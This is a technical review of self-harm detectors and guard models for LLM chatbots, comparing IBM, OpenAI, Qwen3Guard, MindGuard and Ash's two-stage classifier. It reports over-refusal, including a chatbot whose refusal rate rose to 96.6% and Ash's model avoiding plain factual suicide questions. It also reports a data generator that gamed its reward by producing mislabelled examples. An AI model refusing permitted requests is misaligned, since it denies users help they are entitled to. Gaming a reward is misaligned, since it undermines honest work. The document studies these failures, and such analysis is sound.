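The paper compares the detectors' accuracy on test texts, 97.43% for two classes and 96.60% for three, and suggests that two classes need a simpler boundary. But the detectors were tested on different sets of texts. The published error rates imply that self-harm texts made up about half of the two-class test set and a third of the three-class one. They also imply that the three-class detector correctly separated self-harm from harmless texts 97.65% of the time. The 96.60% figure probably also counts confusion between "neutral"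 and "non-self-harm" as an error, which makes no difference in use because both labels mean the text is harmless.

Another printed accuracy is wrong. Zhang and Ren give 88.82% for the three-class detector on InstructLab's answers, and DeLuca and colleagues repeat it. The detector had no misses and a false positive rate of 0.18%, so its accuracy should be about 99.82%. The answers are doubtful evidence anyway, because the number of real cases drops from 16 to six without explanation.

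### Why harmless examples might raise recall

Zhang and Ren say that the two-class detector's positive examples were all written by humans, and the posts predate ChatGPT. Yet the detector's recall on the logs rose from 36% to 96% without any machine-written positives. This suggests that the original detector missed self-harm in the logs mainly because its negative examples were too narrow.

The false flags from the logs presumably share much of r/SuicideWatch's alarming vocabulary. Training on them would keep a classifier from relying on such words alone, as the harmless recipe containing "cut" does in the example of the two rules. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and Ren did not examine which features either detector used.

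The comparison between the two-class and three-class detectors calls for caution. DeLuca and colleagues write that the three-class detector's positive examples included some real cases from the logs, while Zhang and Ren mention only forum posts. If the two-class detector had the same positives, it may have learned from machine-written cases too. Zhang and Ren also tuned the training settings for the three-class detector, which may explain some of its improvement.

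The result also doesn't rule out machine authorship as part of the cause. The neutral texts came from logs of prompts and responses, so they probably included harmless machine-written text, and the detector may have needed those examples to adapt to a chatbot's style. And if the benchmark's real self-harm cases are mostly prompts, it barely tested the detector on machine-written self-harm text.

### What checking flags leaves out

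Checking the messages a detector flags cannot uncover the cases it missed. On the benchmark, this procedure would have found the 32 real cases that the original detector caught and none of the other 57. Adding those 32 to the training set would mostly provide more examples of what the detector already caught. The new detectors did catch most of the 57, but if every version scored a kind of message near zero, that kind would stay out of the training data however often IBM repeated the procedure.

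Zhang and Ren also do not say whether they kept the benchmark items out of the training set, although both came from the same logs. The 74 false flags in the benchmark are the sort of text they were collecting as neutral examples. If they drew those examples at random from the false flags in all 156 million log records, only one or two of the 74 would probably end up in the training set. But if they used the portion of the logs that the annotators labelled for the benchmark, the overlap could be large. The training set could also contain near-copies of benchmark items, because some of the platform's traffic comes from programs, which may send the same request many times with small changes.

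Overlap would mainly make the false positive rate look lower than it is, since the training set contained few or no real cases from the logs. The InstructLab results also ease this concern because they come from a different source. There, the three-class detector caught all of the few real cases, with far fewer false flags than the original. On the public test sets, however, both retrained detectors still had low recall.

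*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a safer way to retrain a document classifier that learns from its own traffic. The operator keeps a fixed test set that never enters the training data and marks certain classes as critical. The software rejects a new version that scores lower on the fixed set, or whose F1 falls on any critical class, even if overall accuracy improves. For a self-harm detector, the fixed set would need a good number of real cases that the current version misses, which are the hardest to find.

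### Active learning at OpenAI

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Markov and colleagues addressed this problem with active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the texts that people label next. They took a large random sample of OpenAI's production text, masked personal information and scored every item. For labelling, they chose some items with high scores, which were likely to be harmful, and others with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. They picked the rest at random, so that annotators might also see harmful text that the model had confidently scored as safe.

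To measure the benefit, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the new model scored 500,000 production texts, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. They ran the procedure once with active learning and once with purely random selection.

Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts chosen by active learning and 0.09% of those chosen at random, a ratio of 20.6. If these percentages cover all three rounds, active learning found about 110 self-harm cases and random sampling found about five, for the same amount of labelling. The exact ratio is unreliable because random sampling found so few cases, but the other categories had ratios between 10 and 22, so the advantage is real.

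Active learning distorts prevalence by design. Texts chosen this way make good training examples, but an operator who wants to measure precision or recall in production still needs a random sample or must correct for the selection.

### What labelled production text added

Markov and colleagues also compared three training sets. The smallest had about 90,000 labelled public examples from academic datasets and web pages. The next added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the largest added another 60,000 labelled production texts. They trained two models on each set, one with domain-adversarial training and one without, and tested all six on production text. The table shows the AUPRC for self-harm, averaged over three training runs.

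| Labelled training text | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| Public, synthetic and production | 0.621 | 0.632 |

When trained on public data alone, the model was close to useless for detecting self-harm in production. Adding the synthetic examples made little difference, but this was not a fair test of synthetic data for self-harm because the examples were template sentences meant to correct errors on hate speech.

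Labelled production text raised the AUPRC sevenfold, which agrees with IBM's result. But OpenAI's production examples included real cases, and active learning had probably supplied many more of these than the public datasets contained. Their labels also followed OpenAI's own definition of self-harm, while those in the academic datasets may not have. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the texts' style, their topics, the number of real cases or the labels themselves.

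### Learning from production text without labels

Domain-adversarial training needs production texts but no labels for them. It is meant to stop a classifier from relying on features that differ between the old domain and the new one. OpenAI's version trains three parts together. An encoder turns each text into a vector. A classifier, trained on the labelled public texts, predicts the harm categories from that vector. A domain critic computes a single number from the same vector and learns to make the average of that number differ as much as possible between public and production texts.

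The encoder has two goals. It has to produce vectors that let the classifier get the labels right, and it has to keep the critic's two averages close together. In symbols, training looks for

min over encoder and classifier of [ L_c + λ · max over critic of L_d ]

where L_c is the ordinary classification error and L_d is the gap between the critic's averages. Markov and colleagues set λ to 0.01. They also kept each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, because otherwise the critic could make the gap as large as it liked by scaling up its output. With this restriction, the largest gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another.

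Public examples, for instance, were usually much shorter than production texts. If the vectors encode length, the critic can use it to widen the gap. The encoder can close the gap by dropping that information, which also stops the classifier from treating short length as a sign of hate speech. In terms of the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the method tries to reduce the divergence between the domains while keeping the source error low, but it cannot correct for labels that mean different things in the two domains.

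With 100,000 unlabelled production texts, the method raised the self-harm AUPRC from 0.063 to 0.281 on public data. That gain is useful to a company that has logs but no labels yet, though 0.281 is far below the 0.621 reached with labelled production text. Once those labels were added to the training data, the method added only 0.011. It also slightly lowered the scores for hateful content and violence at that stage, perhaps because no single representation suited both domains well.

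### Synthetic production text and the health-advice detector

A company may have no production text before launch, or no permission to use it. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write their first self-harm examples. In each prompt, they specified the kind of self-harm, the narrator, the type of text and a random word to include, and told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm". They found synthetic examples helpful when they had little other data and when people checked the labels. But when they added twice as many synthetic texts as labelled ones and took each label from the prompt, their classifier got worse.

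IBM tried synthetic data for its health-advice detector. Like the three-class self-harm detector, it has an extra label. It sorts an LLM's output into health advice, health-related text without advice, and general content, and the last two both count as negative. The general-content examples are meant to reduce false flags, because most of the text a detector processes in use has nothing to do with health.

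In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) make training examples for this detector from existing ones. They ask an LLM which question a given text could answer, then put that question to the LLM and keep its reply. The reply should cover roughly the same subject in a chatbot's style. The original label may not fit the reply, so an older classifier sorts the replies by predicted label and groups similar ones into clusters. They have a person label only the text at the centre of each cluster, then copy that label to the rest. In a check of two texts per cluster, 87.5% to 100% of the copied labels were right, depending on the source of the texts.

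The detector's test set was HeAL, a hand-labelled benchmark that Cheng, Gentile and Li (2024) introduced in *Don't be my Doctor!* The published percentages are consistent with a set of 402 texts, 241 of which contain health advice.

| Training text or model | Correct, out of 402 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real datasets | 327 | 86.73% | 81.33% |
| Synthetic text | 330 | 92.46% | 76.35% |
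| Real and synthetic, mixed | 324 | 89.76% | 76.35% |
| Two stages | 343 | 89.91% | 85.06% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 328 | 79.51% | 93.36% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the mixture did worse than either source alone, but the differences are three and six texts, too few to mean much. The two-stage method did better. Its first stage combined real health datasets with synthetic general content, and its second used only synthetic text generated from examples of health advice. (They report that swapping the kinds of seed text between the stages removed the gain. The figures for that test are identical in every column to those for Llama 3 70B, however, so one row may be a copying mistake.)

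More real data might have worked just as well. DeLuca and colleagues describe a version of the detector trained on five academic datasets and don't mention any synthetic text among them. Its accuracy was 85.07%, which corresponds to 342 correct answers. HeAL is also a poor test of the general-content label, because about 60% of its texts contain health advice, while the label is meant to prevent false flags in traffic where almost no texts do.

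Backprompting would be harder to use for self-harm. If the starting text is a suicidal post, an LLM's reply to the matching question will probably offer support instead of expressing a wish to die. Even with health advice, the reply often fell into a different category from the starting text. Only 18% of the replies generated from one dataset contained health advice, compared with 54% for another. Synthetic conversations, like those used to train the *MindGuard* detector, avoid this difficulty because an LLM plays the user.

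Synthetic text can also move a detector's scores in unhelpful ways. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter guardrail on ToxicChat and two other datasets. They then found examples that it handled badly but could still learn from, used a larger model to generate 10,000 similar ones, and retrained the guardrail.

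On ToxicChat's test prompts, the AUPRC rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572. The guardrail had become better at ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones, but worse at separating them at the threshold in use. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. Ilin and colleagues then rewarded the generator for examples that the guardrail misclassified, and after two rounds the AUPRC had fallen to 0.694 and F1 to 0.470. The generator had learned to increase its reward by writing safe texts when it should have written unsafe ones, and vice versa, so the guardrail was trained on mislabeled examples.

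### How long a retrained detector lasts

A detector that fits this year's logs may not fit next year's, when users raise different topics and the platform offers different LLMs. DeLuca and colleagues report that IBM periodically updates its detectors with production text. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* starts each round of retraining from the same base model and uses all the data kept from earlier rounds. This prevents the guardrail from forgetting old cases and lets operators drop a bad round without carrying its errors into the next.

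Some detectors have no encoder of their own and instead classify embeddings, the lists of numbers that the guarded LLM computes for each text. These detectors have a further problem because updating the LLM changes the embeddings even when the text stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding noise to a toxicity classifier's input embeddings. The classifier's AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so an operator who monitored only confidence might not notice the failure.

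Sahoo and colleagues say that a noise level of 0.02 rotates the embedding by about one degree, but by their formula for random noise, the rotation is about 31 degrees. The formula adds separate noise at the 0.02 level to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the total noise has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding.

The paper reports the same collapse after adding one small fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. The test may contain an error. The paper's appendix also acknowledges that the noise used may not resemble real updates.

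Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used real updates and got a very different result. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of public LLMs, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped in an updated version of the LLM. Across 18 tests, the classifiers ranked prompts about as well as before, with the AUC never changing by more than 0.0058. But the false positive rate at the old threshold at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

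In these cases the classifier did not need retraining. Shire and Kim rescored a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated LLM and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests of their first phase, this brought the false positive rate back to its target without any new labels.

IBM's self-harm detector uses its own copy of BERT, so a new LLM on the platform cannot change the score the detector gives a particular sentence. The new LLM can, however, change which sentences the detector receives. Testing on a stored set of old prompts would not reveal this drift, so IBM would have to label new text from the logs.

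## Other remedies: different detectors, thresholds and responses

Retraining the detector requires system logs and people to label them. An operator who lacks either can replace the detector with a larger model, run a second model after it, adjust its threshold, or change what happens after a flag.

### Guard models and written policies

Guard models are LLMs, so their pretraining covered text on almost every subject. They should therefore misclassify a recipe or a contract less often than a classifier trained on two forums does.

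Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained the Qwen3Guard family of guard models on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Some came in pairs with the same form but different content, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the models could not judge danger by the verb alone. The models have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and cover 119 languages and dialects.

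Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. To find examples, the team split its training data in two. It trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, ran both on the other half, and labelled a text "controversial" if the two disagreed about it. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

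The choice of mode makes a large difference. On ToxicChat's prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 is 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, a dataset with a stricter definition of unsafe, it is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. Qwen's headline average of 90.0% over seven sets of English prompts uses the better mode for each set, which an operator can't identify without labelled text of its own. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a competing guard.

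These scores combine all kinds of harm. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the seven sets, includes suicide and self-harm, and the same model scored 99.5% on it in strict mode. But all 100 of its prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Qwen's narrow self-harm category covers text that encourages self-harm or details methods, so a message that only discloses distress may fall outside it.

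Other guards let the operator write the definition. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the operator sends a written policy along with the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a label. An operator who wants to include disclosures of distress, or leave out song lyrics, can edit the policy instead of relabelling thousands of examples. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, such a change takes hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for services with teenage users.

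OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, or who care more about label quality than speed. Maginative reports that the larger version was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test of several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Neither figure is specific to self-harm. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's technical report, notes that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time the model needs can make it impractical to run all the time.

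The larger version of the guard does roughly 46 times as much work per token as BERT-base. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, it uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token and fits on one H100, an expensive data-centre processor. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters. The guard also has to generate its reasoning before it gives a label.

### MindGuard, a detector designed with clinicians

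Farinhas and colleagues built MindGuard by further training the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard on synthetic therapy conversations. With advice from clinicians, they wrote roughly 300 scenarios that described a patient's background and how the risk develops. One LLM played the patient and another the therapist. They then had the LLM GLM-4.6 label each of the patient's messages five times, given the whole conversation, and used the majority label.

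This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 62% of them safe. Some of the safe messages were deliberately written with alarming words but no present danger. They serve the same purpose as the false flags IBM collected from its logs, but don't require logs.

The test set was the 1,134 messages that psychologists had labelled, about 42 of them unsafe. For each detector, the researchers found the threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe messages, or about 38, and measured the false positive rate at that threshold. The table also gives the false positive rate at 95% recall. The counts and precision are calculated from the published rates.

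| Detector | False positive rate at 90% recall | False flags among 1,092 harmless messages | Precision | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 34 | 53% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 45 | 46% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 72 | 35% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 92 | 29% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 15.0% | 164 | 19% | 25.7% |
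| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 898 | 4% | 93.1% |

MindGuard 8B made about a fifth as many false flags as Qwen3Guard 8B. Size cannot explain the gap, because MindGuard 8B is Qwen3Guard 8B with extra training. Part of the gap arises because Qwen3Guard does not accept custom categories and so used its own, whereas Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard had MindGuard's categories in their instructions.

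The result for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard may reflect the scoring method more than the model. Farinhas and colleagues used as the score the probability that each guard assigned to the word "unsafe". A model that reasons before giving a label often assigns that label a probability near one, so the cases it misses probably get scores close to zero. Reaching 90% recall then requires a threshold so low that most harmless messages also score above it.

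MindGuard's advantage over Llama Guard is smaller, and the test favoured it. MindGuard was trained on the same categories used to label the test, and psychologists played the patients. Most of the researchers work at Sword Health, which sells digital health care and has its own AI therapist, although it has released the MindGuard models for others to use. The test had only 42 unsafe messages, so a few unusual ones could move every threshold in the table.

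At the 0.05% prevalence that OpenAI reports, a detector with MindGuard 8B's rates would be right in about one of every 70 flags in a general chatbot. The true share is probably higher, because messages in a therapy session are much harder to classify than requests for code, but Farinhas and colleagues did not test MindGuard on ordinary chatbot traffic.

They did test whether the flags changed how an AI therapist responded. In 725 simulated conversations for each setup, an LLM playing a patient started with everyday stress and later revealed a crisis. When the detector flagged a message, the software instructed the therapist LLM to intervene. Without a detector, GLM-4.6 as the therapist carried on as normal in 25.1% of conversations. MindGuard 4B reduced this to 7.6%, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard to about 14%. However, GLM-4.6 also judged the results and had labelled MindGuard's training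 data. If it misclassified some kinds of crisis, MindGuard would have learned the same errors and the evaluation would have missed them.

### A fast detector followed by a slow one

A two-stage system runs a fast detector on every message and a slower, more accurate model only on the messages the detector flags. Suppose a million messages include 500 real cases, a prevalence of 0.05%. The first stage has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 2%. The second stage confirms 90% of the real cases that reach it and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless messages that do.

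| | Real cases flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 480 | 19,990 | 2.3% | 96% |
| After the second stage | 432 | about 1,000 | 30% | 86% |

Precision rises thirteenfold, while recall falls by ten points because both stages must flag a case. The slow model processes only 2% of the messages. The average delay is 0.058 seconds if the first stage takes 0.038 seconds and the second takes 0.966, the delays quoted earlier for a small guardrail and for GPT-4o.

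The 5% in this example has to be the second stage's error rate on harmless messages that the first stage wrongly flagged, which are harder to classify than average. If the error rate on those is 20%, about 4,000 harmless messages are still flagged and precision is under 10%. A second stage also cannot recover messages that the first one missed. Even with a perfect second stage behind IBM's original detector, recall on the logs would have stayed at 36%, so the operator would first have to lower the detector's threshold.

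The best field evidence on such a system comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* describes Ash's safety classifier, which has the same two stages. An embedding-based model flags any message that might concern suicide or self-injury, and an LLM then checks the flag. If the LLM confirms it, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. Slingshot also trained the chatbot to recognise risk and offer a helpline on its own. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies or internal state.

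To look for misses, the researchers took 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. They ran another LLM as a judge four times on each conversation. Clinicians then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the safety classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the judge had to flag a conversation | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
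| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as real risk | 45 | 35 |
| Real risk with no crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 |

The two-stage classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In one conversation, a user created a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. Two systems that fail on different messages can therefore protect users better than either does alone.

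The classifier's recall is less impressive, and the study does not calculate it. Clinicians didn't review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. If all were real cases, the classifier caught 456 out of 536, or 85%. The true figure may be much lower. Clinicians also found six real cases in 600 random conversations, which would mean about 200 in the full 20,000. In that case the classifier missed two in five. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the total could easily be twice as high.

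The published failure rate of 0.38% is also lower than it should be, because it divides the three failures by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which clinicians found no risk. The audit was designed to find missed cases, so it did not count banners shown to people who did not need them. Four of the study's six researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

### Moving the threshold

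A detector's threshold is easy to change, but catching more unsafe messages this way also means flagging more safe ones. Raising MindGuard 8B's recall from 90% to 95% catches about two more unsafe messages in the test set and flags another 25 safe ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. Let q be the probability that a message is a real case, a the harm done by a false flag and b the harm done by a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − q)a, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of qb. Flagging is better when

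q > a / (a + b)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking someone, the operator should flag any message with more than a 1% chance of being real. Now suppose the operator shows a banner instead of blocking, and a needless banner does a tenth as much harm as a needless block. The threshold falls to about 0.1%. A milder response therefore justifies a lower threshold, which helps to recover missed cases. (The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, corrected for the prevalence in use.)

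Reviewers' time also limits how many conversations a detector can usefully flag. In the Ash audit's September round, clinicians reviewed 276 conversations and found no risk in 231. They could not keep up this workload, so in December the researchers counted a conversation as flagged only if the judge flagged it in three of its four runs. This rule would have removed 318 of September's 576 flags, but none of the three failures. On the 600 random conversations, it caught all six real cases and wrongly flagged five harmless conversations. With so few cases, the true recall could be as low as 54%.

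### Checking the response as well as the prompt

A guard that reads only the prompt has to predict how the LLM will respond. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that relying on this prediction is the root cause of over-refusal, because an LLM may answer a risky request with a warning or decline it without the guard's intervention. Blocking the prompt then keeps a safe response from the user.

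Li and Zhan's system, OutGuard, works with models that accept both images and text. It uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Usually only a few words in a harmful answer are harmful, so the classifier for each layer learns which tokens to weight most heavily. OutGuard then combines the predictions from the most reliable layers by vote. They report that it is about as safe as existing guards and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

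The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers who rent an LLM through an online service usually can't use it. It also ties the classifiers to one model, and an update could shift their false positive rates, as Shire and Kim found with similar classifiers.

Waiting for the response also makes the exact definition of "unsafe" less important. For Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between strict and loose mode reached 15.4 points on one set of English prompts but was never more than 6.3 on responses. Qwen suggests that dataset builders disagree about prompts because some would let a borderline prompt through and rely on the LLM to answer safely, while others would block it. Waiting adds delay, because an ordinary guard needs the complete response. Qwen also offers a version that labels each token as the LLM produces it and can stop an answer partway, though it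 is slightly less accurate.

Checking the LLM's responses is not enough for self-harm. If someone mentions a plan to die while asking for help with a cover letter, the LLM may write a harmless cover letter. A guard that looks for harmful answers will pass it, and the person will get no offer of help. Catching such disclosures therefore still requires a detector on the prompt, but the detector doesn't need to be able to block the request.

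### Support in place of a refusal

In OneShield, an operator can change how the system responds to a flag by editing the Policy Manager's rules. One rule could pass a flagged prompt to the LLM and add a helpline number, and another could block a response containing instructions for self-harm. Under the first rule, a false flag would only add a few lines of unneeded text.

Ash works similarly. After a confirmed flag, the conversation continues under the banner, with closer monitoring of the chatbot's messages for up to five turns. A user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner, but the chatbot can keep discussing the attempt without switching to a crisis script.

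There is little direct evidence on how people in distress react to a refusal. Farinhas and colleagues argue that breaking off a conversation can cut people off from support and feed a cycle of shame and silence, but they collected no data from users. They rely partly on a 2005 study of what patients hide from therapists, done long before people confided in chatbots. They also cite Ni and Yang, who proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in 2025. In one of the three failures in the Ash audit, the chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a helpline number, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. One case can't settle whether conversation is safer than a referral, and a controlled comparison would be hard to run ethically.

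Operators can also train the LLM itself to respond safely without refusing. Qwen tried this with a small chatbot and a set of mostly harmful test prompts. Rewarding the chatbot only for answers that Qwen3Guard labelled safe raised its refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, and the rate fell to 5.3%. One automatic judge still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. Another rated 86.5% safe, compared with 99.7% for the chatbot that refused nearly everything, so making the chatbot more helpful may have made some of its answers less safe.

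A supportive reply can also be a polite refusal. *Beyond Simulations* put 30 questions about suicide to Ash's model 100 times each, without the classifier or the banner. When asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, the model answered directly 7% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. A student writing an essay would find this almost as unhelpful as a block. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. However, Ash gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of a set of risky self-harm prompts, compared with 8.2% to 44% for the six general models. The researchers acknowledge that its indirectness could reflect either good judgement about risk or indiscriminate avoidance.

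### Small detectors or general guards

Small detectors use little enough computing power to run on everything. OneShield runs its detectors in parallel, so the total wait is the time the slowest one takes, and all of them can work without a graphics processor. DeLuca and colleagues report that the slowest, which finds personal data, takes an average of 0.521 milliseconds for prompts of up to 150 tokens. That is surprisingly fast, because BERT-base needs about 25 billion arithmetic operations for 150 tokens, and doing them in half a millisecond would take a powerful graphics processor. The measurement may have used one, or the unit may be wrong.

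Small detectors also give a company more control. It can run the model on its own machines, fix one category without affecting the others, and set a separate threshold for each. But every new category or language requires another set of labelled examples, and a detector trained on a narrow set can fail badly, as IBM's first one did. A general guard covers many categories and languages from the start, and one that reads a policy can apply a new definition without retraining.

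No published test appears to have run IBM's retrained three-class detector and a general guard on the same self-harm texts, so the published scores don't establish which is more accurate. IBM's detector wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless texts in the company's logs. MindGuard 8B wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless messages from therapy sessions, which are far more likely to resemble real cases. The MindGuard results show that a specialised detector need not be small. The smaller MindGuard has 4 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as BERT-base, and most of its advantage over Qwen3Guard came from fewer than 6,000 well-chosen examples.
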